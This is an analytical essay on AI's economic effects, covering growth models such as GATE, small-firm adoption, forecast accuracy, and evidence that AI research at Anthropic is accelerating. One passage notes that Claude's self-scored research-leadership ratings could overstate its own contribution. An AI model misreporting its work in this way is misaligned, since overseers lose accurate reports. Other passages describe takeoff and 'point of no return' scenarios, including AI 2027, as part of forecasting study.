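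Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They then add three optional frictions together: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't move to new tasks. With these frictions, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

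The model's default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model also calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI says the model's outputs are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that GATE doesn't model how technology spreads through the economy. *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues more broadly that, by leaving out regulatory, legal and social friction, Epoch hasn't modelled the questions that matter most for predicting what happens without a takeoff. GATE also leaves out some things that would raise growth, such as AI's effect on research outside computing.

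Tasks are easier to substitute for one another in GATE, whose default setting implies an elasticity of about 0.6, than in Jones and Tonetti's model, but both models have weak links. The more important difference is how they set the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti base it on several decades of history, so it reflects slow adoption, while GATE derives it from computing power and assumes immediate adoption.

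A lag for small firms would therefore add something that GATE lacks. The five-year example above gives a rough estimate of its effect, since 20% growth is within the range that GATE produces. On those figures, slow small firms would delay GATE's boom by a year or two, perhaps three, but wouldn't prevent it. The correction would be much bigger if large firms also took years to adopt, as Amodei and most of the research on reorganisation suggest they do.

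### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that slow adopters matter more than such a calculation implies, because they make up a growing share of the economy. He starts from the cost disease described by William Baumol and William Bowen. When factories become more productive, wages rise everywhere, including in schools and theatres that work much as they did before. Schools and theatres then become more expensive relative to factory goods, and take up a larger share of people's income.

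Cowen argues that much of GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, such as universities, and that these sectors will be slow to adopt AI and to use it well. As AI improves elsewhere, their share of the economy grows, so measured growth slows.

Cowen also expects people to become the bottleneck inside organisations that do adopt AI. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress would be limited by how quickly regulators could approve them. Suppose research on a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take eight. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the total only from 12 years to 8.4. Cowen thinks that where people and AI work closely together, the weakest performer may set the pace, and that the weakest performer will increasingly be the person.

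He estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, but calls this "very much a guess". After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, assuming 2% growth without AI.

In the worked example, when large firms double their productivity, small firms' share of spending rises from 43.5% to 61% if the elasticity is 0.5, but falls to 35% if it is 2. Cowen's main argument therefore holds only when buyers have no good alternative to slow producers, who then take a larger share of spending. Buyers often have no good alternative to hospitals, schools and government offices, many of which are large organisations with guaranteed funding, but clients can much more easily leave a slow accountancy firm. This makes the argument stronger for protected organisations than for small firms in general, although it does apply to small firms in care,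 repairs and other work that is hard to replace.

Potlogea and Ho weren't replying to Cowen, but they argue that people overrate the cost disease as a limit on growth. In GATE, growth usually still accelerates greatly even when bottlenecks are much tighter, so weak links alone needn't keep growth low. This result doesn't address the point about the Faculty Senate, because GATE's planner doesn't need a committee's approval.

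In *The Great Inflection* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped build GATE, argued that AI could raise output ten to a hundredfold even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. The lower figure is plausible in a simple version of the task model. If everyone moves into the remaining quarter of tasks, people can do four times as much of them. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output in the other tasks multiplies the gain by another four, for a total of 16. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the total is about seven, and a hundredfold gain needs an elasticity of about 0.7.

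The economist Matt Clancy answered that none of this is new. Machines took over work from dockers, assembly workers and human calculators, and the people they replaced moved to other jobs. Rising wages increased the incentive to automate the remaining work. Yet US growth stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed expensive changes elsewhere in the economy before they were useful. AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the surrounding work. This resembles Patel's argument that a capable AI worker would be easier to take on than a new employee. It is a good reason to expect faster adoption of very capable AI, but only where organisations want the savings. Where an organisation doesn't, progress depends on whether its customers can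 go elsewhere.

### How economies go round slow firms

American retailing in the 1990s shows that an industry can become much more productive without its slow firms improving. In a 2006 paper, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that virtually all the growth in output per worker came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed, and very little came from existing shops improving. A particularly large part of the growth came from national chains opening shops that replaced independent ones.

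Retail therefore modernized without many small retailers learning to run a modern supply chain, because chains that could run one took their customers. This replacement still took years, since a chain has to find sites, put up buildings and hire people. Retail was also well suited to replacement because a chain can sell the same goods as an independent shop. A chain would have more trouble replacing a trusted family solicitor.

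#### Losing market share

The speed of replacement depends on how large an advantage the fast firms have. Suppose slow firms have 43.5% of a market in which the elasticity is 4, and fast firms pass on all their savings to customers. The slow firms' eventual share of sales would be:

| Cut in fast firms' costs | Slow firms' share of sales |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.5% |
| 4% | 41% |
| 10% | 36% |
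| 50% | 9% |

The gains from AI measured so far would barely change market shares, which may be why so few owners feel pressure to adopt. If AI halved adopters' costs, most customers would leave the slow firms. Some owners would then adopt to survive, so adoption and the shift of customers to faster firms would speed up together. In a market where the elasticity is below 1, slow firms' share of sales would rise instead, and they could continue without adopting.

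#### Acquisition

A company that buys a slow firm can install its own systems without persuading the old owner. A chain of veterinary clinics, for example, can work out once how to use AI for bookings and records, then copy the set-up to each clinic it buys. This spreads the fixed cost of adoption across many clinics.

New owners don't necessarily bring much AI to the small firms they buy, though. Among Ramp's customers, companies owned by private equity spend far less on AI per employee than venture-backed ones, perhaps because they are in industries with less use for it.

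#### AI inside other firms' products

Software suppliers can bring AI to small firms much faster than competitors can replace those firms. When a bookkeeping package adds AI, every subscriber gets it with the next update. The supplier's engineers do the work that thousands of owners would otherwise have to do separately.

This works best for tasks that are similar in every firm, such as matching payments to invoices, and it doesn't reorganise the firm. Small firms can also benefit without using AI themselves. If an accountant uses AI to prepare tax returns and charges less, the accountant's clients gain, even though a survey would count them as non-users.

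#### Know-how that moves with people

Slow firms can also catch up by hiring. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI specialists as they moved between about 16,000 US companies. It found that companies became more productive when they hired from others that had invested in AI. After adjusting for workforce size, the benefit was two to three times as large as for older information technology.

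New AI staff brought large gains if they came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, but little gain if they came from other companies. Wang and colleagues think this is because AI staff at the first kind of company had learned to fit AI to a business as well as to build it.

A firm with ten staff will rarely hire an AI specialist, so bringing in AI skills through hiring probably helps mid-sized companies more. But as ordinary office workers learn to use AI, small firms may get the same benefit from hiring a bookkeeper who used it in their last job.

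#### AI-native start-ups

Start-ups can build their work around AI from the beginning, without having to replace old systems or retrain staff. In the experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning, start-ups that learned how other companies had reorganised around AI earned far more on average than the control group. If firms like these compete with slow ones, a small difference in know-how could shift a lot of business to them.

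But a typical new business is more like a hairdresser or a building firm than the high-growth start-ups in the experiment. Because the experiment compared start-ups with each other, it also can't show how much business they took from older firms.

### How fast replacement alone would raise adoption

Even if no existing small firm ever changed its mind about AI, new firms would gradually replace old ones. In a typical recent year, roughly 9% of US firms with employees are new, and nearly as many close. About half of new firms close within five years, so many of the firms that close opened recently. At these rates, about a third of all firms would have opened since the start after five years, and a little over half after ten.

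About 24% of small firms in the US now use AI. The table shows how that share would rise if existing firms stayed as they are and AI had no effect on which firms closed.

| Share of new firms that use AI | Adoption rate after 5 years | Adoption rate after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 41% | 51% |
| 100% | 49% | 64% |

Even if every new firm used AI, new firms would raise the adoption rate by only about five percentage points a year at first. The rate for US firms rose by about seven points in the 11 months to October 2026, so most of that increase must have come from existing firms that started using AI.

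The replacement of old firms by new ones is probably adding very little to AI adoption at the moment. Chase payment records show that only 6.5% of the small businesses that opened in 2025 paid for AI from the start, although many more may have used free tools. New firms would raise the average only if they were much more likely to use AI than the firms they replace.

Replacement by start-ups is even slower when measured by output. New firms employ only about 2% of US workers in their first year, and many close before they grow. A start-up with five staff that doubles in size every year needs seven years to pass 600. If AI lets a company grow without hiring, it could gain customers faster, but it still has to find them and earn their trust. Fast firms that are already large have the customers, sites and money to expand, so they can usually take business from slow firms sooner than start-ups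 can.

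## Forecasts of adoption and growth, and how they have fared

AI has spread among US firms faster than the Census Bureau's 2024 trend implied, but AI's abilities have exceeded forecasts by much more. Growth forecasts have held up so far, but this was an easy test because most of them assumed that AI would have little visible effect by now.

### A straight line from 2024

In December 2024, the U.S. Census Bureau estimated how long firms of different sizes would take to reach 25% AI use if recent trends continued. For each size class, it fitted a straight line to 26 rounds of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), from September 2023 to August 2024. On the fitted lines, use rose from 4.6% to 5.8% among firms with one to four employees, or 0.05 percentage points every two weeks. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%, or 0.11 points every two weeks.

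A year has 26 two-week periods, so the smallest firms were gaining 1.3 points a year. They had 19.2 points to go, which would take 14.8 years, or until 2039. The largest firms were gaining about 2.9 points a year and had 17.2 points to go, which would take six years, or until 2030. The date for the smallest firms is very sensitive to the slope. Any slope between 0.045 and 0.055 points rounds to 0.05, so the wait could be anywhere from 13 to 16 years from rounding alone.

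Adoption outpaced the trend within months. Judging by Allen's figures, the rate for all US firms on the same survey question rose by about 2 points in the year to September 2024 and by 3.9 points in the following year. At the faster pace, the rate would reach 25% in 2029, rather than in 2034 at the earlier pace.

The Bureau's lines, extended to September 2025, give about 7% for the smallest firms and 11% for the largest. In Willison's chart, every size class was between 7% and 13% that month. The smallest firms were probably close to the overall rate of 9.6%, because they make up 57% of all firms. If so, the Bureau's line for them was already more than two points too low after a year.

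The forecast was too low by a few points, although the Bureau's newer figures make it look a decade too slow. On the broader question that the Bureau has asked since November 2025, 37% of the largest firms used AI by May 2026, four years before they were forecast to reach 25%. By August, so did roughly a fifth of the smallest, according to Poleg. These figures aren't directly comparable with the forecast, because the new wording alone raised the overall rate about 1.8-fold. If it had the same effect among the smallest firms, a fifth on the new question is equivalent to about 11% on the old one, compared with 8.4% on the Bureau's line.

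### Other curves through the same points

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so a straight line was an odd choice for a 15-year projection. The table shows what logistic curves would have given for the smallest firms. Each passes through 4.6% in September 2023 and 5.8% in August 2024.

| Curve | August 2025 | August 2029 | August 2034 | Reaches 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 7.1% | 12.3% | 18.8% | 2039 |
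| Logistic, ceiling 20% | 7.2% | 13.5% | 18.3% | Never |
| Logistic, ceiling 30% | 7.3% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 2035 |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 2032 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 7.4% | 18.0% | 43.9% | 2031 |

One year after the data end, the five forecasts differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect in a survey. After ten years, they range from 18% to 44%. Another year of data would therefore have done little to show which ceiling was right.

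A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling another way, such as by judging how many tiny firms have any use for AI. Even that number can change quickly. The share of British firms calling AI irrelevant, for example, dropped within a year.

For the largest US firms, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 25% adoption in three years instead of six. That would have been a better forecast, but even the steepest curve for the smallest firms was too low by September 2025. Curves of this kind could not have predicted the speed-up, because they were fitted to a year of data that showed no sign of it.

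Firms' plans were an early sign of faster adoption. EIG noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend. Actual use began to rise faster about six months later.

### What firms expected of themselves

The BTOS asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so each answer can be checked six months later. The first row of the table comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census Bureau working paper, and the later rows come from Allen, EIG and the U.S. Census Bureau. The last two rows use the broader question. The October 2026 rate is the one Kent Applied reports.

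| When firms answered | Used AI then | Expected to use it | Later use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% (September 2024) |
| Start of 2025 | – | 9% | 9% (end of June 2025) |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 21% | 19.8% (early May 2026) |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | 20–23% | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were too high in 2024, about right in early 2025, slightly too high the following winter and too low since then. The winter forecast looks more accurate on quarterly averages. TechInformed reports that over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and that just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

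Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. They describe a learning curve, in which adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. Their July paper predates the October figure, which is higher than anything firms had expected up to May.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' six-month forecasts of the AI use rate were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The rate usually moves by only one to five points in six months, so even an error that small can be a large share of the change. A fair test is whether firms did better than a forecast of no change. They did worse in 2024, with an error of 0.9 points against 0.3, but better for the six months to May 2026, with an error of about 1.5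 points against 2.5.

Nobody can score the predictions firms made in the summer of 2025 either. The Bureau asked about AI use with the old question when firms made them, but had switched to the new one by the time they came due.

A forecast based on firms' plans can closely match the overall adoption rate even if the firms that planned to adopt AI weren't the ones that did. If 4% of firms planned to start and didn't, and another 4% started without having planned to, the forecast would match the actual rate exactly. This matters for small firms because they often get AI through a software update or a chance recommendation rather than a plan.

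Errors also varied by industry. In November 2025, firms in finance and professional services expected their industries' AI adoption rates to rise by only about 3 percentage points in six months, while those in manufacturing, wholesale and education expected 5 or 6. Firms in finance and professional services, which already used AI heavily, underestimated the growth in adoption.

Early adopters' reasons for using AI were a poor guide to what happened next. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with how their industries later developed. Industries whose firms wanted to automate labour used more capital and bought fewer outside services, but labour's contribution to their growth didn't fall significantly. Faster productivity growth was most clearly linked with firms' desire to offer new goods or services. The data cover whole industries, so they could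 easily fail to show what happened at the firms that adopted AI.

### What economists expect from faster AI

The most detailed growth forecasts come from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people they had invited.

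Respondents forecast US growth twice, once on their own view of AI progress and once assuming "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The economists gave this a 14% chance, and a 61% chance to either rapid or moderate progress. The growth figures are medians:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
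| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth 2025–29, own view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–29, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Growth 2045–49, own view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Work hours assisted by AI in 2050, rapid progress | 62% | 60% | 33% |

The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor guide to the effects of very capable AI, because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, when most of that period is over. The later forecasts are more informative. Even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks for 15 years or more, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than if AI progressed as the economists themselves expect, but output would still take 20 years to double, while Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a doubling in four. The AI experts' optimistic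 case (their median 90th percentile) is 9.3%, which would double output in nearly eight years, though some individuals went well above 10%.

AI experts and superforecasters agree almost exactly about the 2020s. For the 2040s, superforecasters expect about half as much AI-assisted work in the rapid scenario as AI experts do, and growth 1.3 percentage points lower. This gap in growth forecasts is smaller than the disagreement within each group. Among AI experts, the median range for growth in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario is 2.3% to 9.3%.

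When economists explained why capable AI would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption by small firms can't explain forecasts this low. In the worked example in the previous section, a five-year lag put the whole economy one to three years behind and then stopped affecting growth. If AI surpassed people in 2030, a lag like that would be over well before 2045. For growth to be only 3.5% in the late 2040s, either most large organisations would also have to be slow to adopt AI for decades, or work that AI still can't do would have to hold back the rest of the economy. Economists may well believe both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic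 Effects of AI*, the respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs.

Karger and colleagues also split the economists' disagreement into a part about how fast AI will improve and a part about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The second part was larger, so news of faster AI progress may not bring their growth forecasts much closer together.

### Capability and revenue ran ahead of adoption

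In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Many came from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
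| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders expected within 6 months took 6 to 18 months.

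Some forecasts of AI's abilities were much more accurate than this list suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a different set, made for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two tests of programming and computer use were fairly close, and AI beat the median forecast by a wide margin only on a hacking test, by 20 points. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. But his selection doesn't easily explain the largest misses. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

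Revenue is a poor measure of the adoption rate. The two companies sell to consumers and to customers worldwide, and among businesses a few very heavy users account for much of the spending. Revenue could easily pass $100 billion while most small firms paid nothing.

The share of work done with AI is a better comparison, and it also exceeded the forecast, by 1.7 points. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey may also have been too cautious in expecting AI to assist with about 10% of work hours in 2030. If Todd's 5.7% measures roughly the same thing as the survey's 2024 baseline of 3.35%, and growth continues at the recent pace, the share will pass 10% before the end of 2028.

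Growth forecasts are harder to score. US output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the 2.0% a year that economists forecast for labour productivity based on their own views of AI. But their forecast is for a five-year average, and AI's likely effect so far is too small to show up in one year's figures. Forecasters who predicted no visible effect have been right, but almost anyone who thought AI would take a few years to matter would have predicted the same.

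A growth forecast can also be right because its errors cancel out. Someone in early 2025 who expected AI to improve slowly and firms to turn each improvement into output almost at once could have forecast growth exactly, even though AI improved quickly and firms were slow to use the improvements. Accuracy about growth so far is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands either AI progress or diffusion. If AI's abilities keep exceeding forecasts and more work is done with its help, but growth still doesn't rise, the more likely explanation will be that each hour of AI-assisted work adds less than people assumed, rather than that too few firms use AI.

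## Whether AI research can speed up without wide adoption

AI research can speed up while most firms barely use AI, and by late 2026 it had probably done so at Anthropic. But research needs enormous computing power, which developers pay for partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect much larger sales later. By a rough estimate, US small businesses supply only about 2% of the leading developers' revenue, so their slow adoption alone would hardly affect research. Slow adoption across the whole economy could slow research a lot if it led investors to cut funding.

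### Why a developer needs few customers

An AI developer can use a new model as soon as it works, before anyone outside the company knows about it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company as one of the earliest adopters of AI. Its staff face few of the obstacles that hold back a small firm, because they know what the model can do, their work is already digital, and they can fix the tool themselves. If the model makes them better at building AI, the next model arrives sooner and helps them more.

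The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against measuring takeoff by GDP because AI research could speed up without wide adoption, while growth speeds up only after firms have put new AI products to use. He cares more about what he calls the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this day could easily come years before growth picks up, because it may require different AI abilities and less time.

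In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new products take several years to spread widely enough to affect output. AI research speeds up in the meantime, so robots and self-driving cars invented years earlier reach the economy at about the same time as far more advanced technology. World growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of growth around 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, although people would have seen years of rapid research and plenty of warnings. Kokotajlo doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and accepts that the point of no return could also come during the growth spurt or after it.

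*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a takeoff that happens mostly inside one company. The fictional developer OpenBrain uses its best systems for its own research and holds some of them back from the public. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer that is better than any human, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because programming is just one part of research. Later systems take over the other parts, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. OpenBrain also sells AI to the public, but its research can speed up before typical businesses reorganise around the product.

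### When the loop keeps accelerating

Whether AI that improves AI leads to a takeoff depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The research organisation Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a takeoff driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a condition for one that depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

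Suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go as follows:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
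| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 8 years | 15.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.7 times as long | 1.5 months | 17 months |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates until software approaches some physical limit. If it is below 1, progress slows unless developers add computers. Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above 1, but the evidence is limited and dates from when people did the research.

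The formula also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They won't if every promising idea needs a test on thousands of chips, because they would have to wait for chips. The more research depends on large experiments, the more money it needs from customers or investors.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described two versions of takeoff in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In the fast version, software improvements alone make AI vastly superhuman within months of AI research being automated, and physical technology hardly changes until afterwards. In the slow version, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development starts only when machines can also do the physical work behind AI, including making chips and building data centres. Even in the slow version, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few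 years of science being automated. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect neither, because they think automating research would speed up science only modestly.

Adoption matters more in the slow version of the loop, since chipmakers, power companies and construction firms would all have to use AI well. Even then, only some industries would need to adopt it. A chip factory has small suppliers that could delay its work, but it doesn't depend on restaurants or hairdressers using AI.

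### What outsiders found at Anthropic

The best evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the assessment's comparison: the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

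The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

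If the pace of research doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without the extra help from AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. That means AI made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace rose only to the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old one, AI made research about 1.3 times as fast.

The evidence behind these figures is mostly hidden. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks cover tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on vaguer work may be slower.

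Some of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That argument fails once the internal models are included. These models had no outside customers, which is good evidence that research can speed up before anyone else adopts the results.

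The speed-up surprised people who follow the field closely. In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that coding models were speeding up the company's work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But it reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers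 saw signs that this could change soon.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports both figures from a securities filing. If code output were a good measure of research progress, Anthropic would be progressing far more than twice as fast.

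Amodei himself calls the share of code written by AI a "very weak criterion". Writing 90% of the lines is much easier than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing features and setting up computers. Patel made a similar point about compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, but nobody says they have automated programming.

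When code is easier to produce, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR's Thomas Kwa analysed an earlier report of an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output and suggested that staff may be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with his analysis. Suppose a researcher spends half the week programming and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If every useful experiment needs both, instant programming would only double the number of useful experiments, and any code beyond that would have to be for something less valuable.

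A better measure is the share of research work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it as one of three indicators for the public, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, grouped them into 378 detailed categories, and rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading a task if it could do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised.

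None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. These ratings may be too high, because one copy of Claude investigated how people did each task and another assigned the score. A model could overstate its own contribution or rely on documents that overstate it.

The 26% doesn't measure speed either. If the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. That is plausible if Claude helps with most of that work, but the index doesn't show whether it does.

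Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. That may happen, but the rise from under 1% to 26% would look much the same if the last fifth of the work were very hard to automate.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold gain from one of Anthropic's models. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI at everything, including meetings and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely.

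### The case that progress needs wide use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will take decades to transform the economy, and that laboratories can't get far ahead in the meantime. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes in detail, divides progress into four stages: invention of new methods, development of products, adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, when organisations and laws change to make use of the products. Each stage depends on the one before, but the early stages also depend on lessons from the later ones.

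AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, because engineers had to find out what went wrong on real roads. For example, nobody had foreseen that a group of parked cars would spend the night honking at each other. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, developers will have to wait until enough people have used the current generation of AI before they can build the next.

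Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to doubt that AI research can speed up without wide adoption. Benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness because the easiest tasks to grade are the least like professional work. GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam, for example, was weak evidence that it could practise law. Much of what workers know is secret or unwritten. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, which societies won't let AI companies run as fast as they like.

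In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By Todd's figures, that share rose to nearly 6% by the end of 2025, which is still small.

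They also doubt that AI could ever be so much better than people that these limits stop mattering. In their view, elections and other complex events are so unpredictable that human experts already forecast them almost as well as possible. They expect people to keep supervising AI because businesses can't make money from systems they don't control.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, because research has contributed only a modest part of past growth. They also argued that research jobs involve much more than abstract reasoning. By the time AI can do all of a researcher's work, it should be able to do many other jobs too, so its effects on the wider economy should already be visible.

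### How well the objections hold up

AI research seems to be one of the easier kinds of work to improve without outside customers. Code either runs or fails, and a training experiment produces a score within hours or days. Developers also have thousands of their own staff and agents using each model all day, which provides much of the feedback that Waymo had to collect on the road. Second Thoughts mentions this reply, and also suggests that an AI superb at programming may develop skills that carry over to other work.

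The evidence from Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in which every step has to wait for wide deployment, but it fits a weaker version, in which only some steps do, quite well. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, the kind AI can get better at through practice in a laboratory. AI could keep improving rapidly at these while remaining mediocre at judging which of a builder's customers will pay late. If so, small firms' slow adoption would leave AI worse at small firms' work, but not at AI research.

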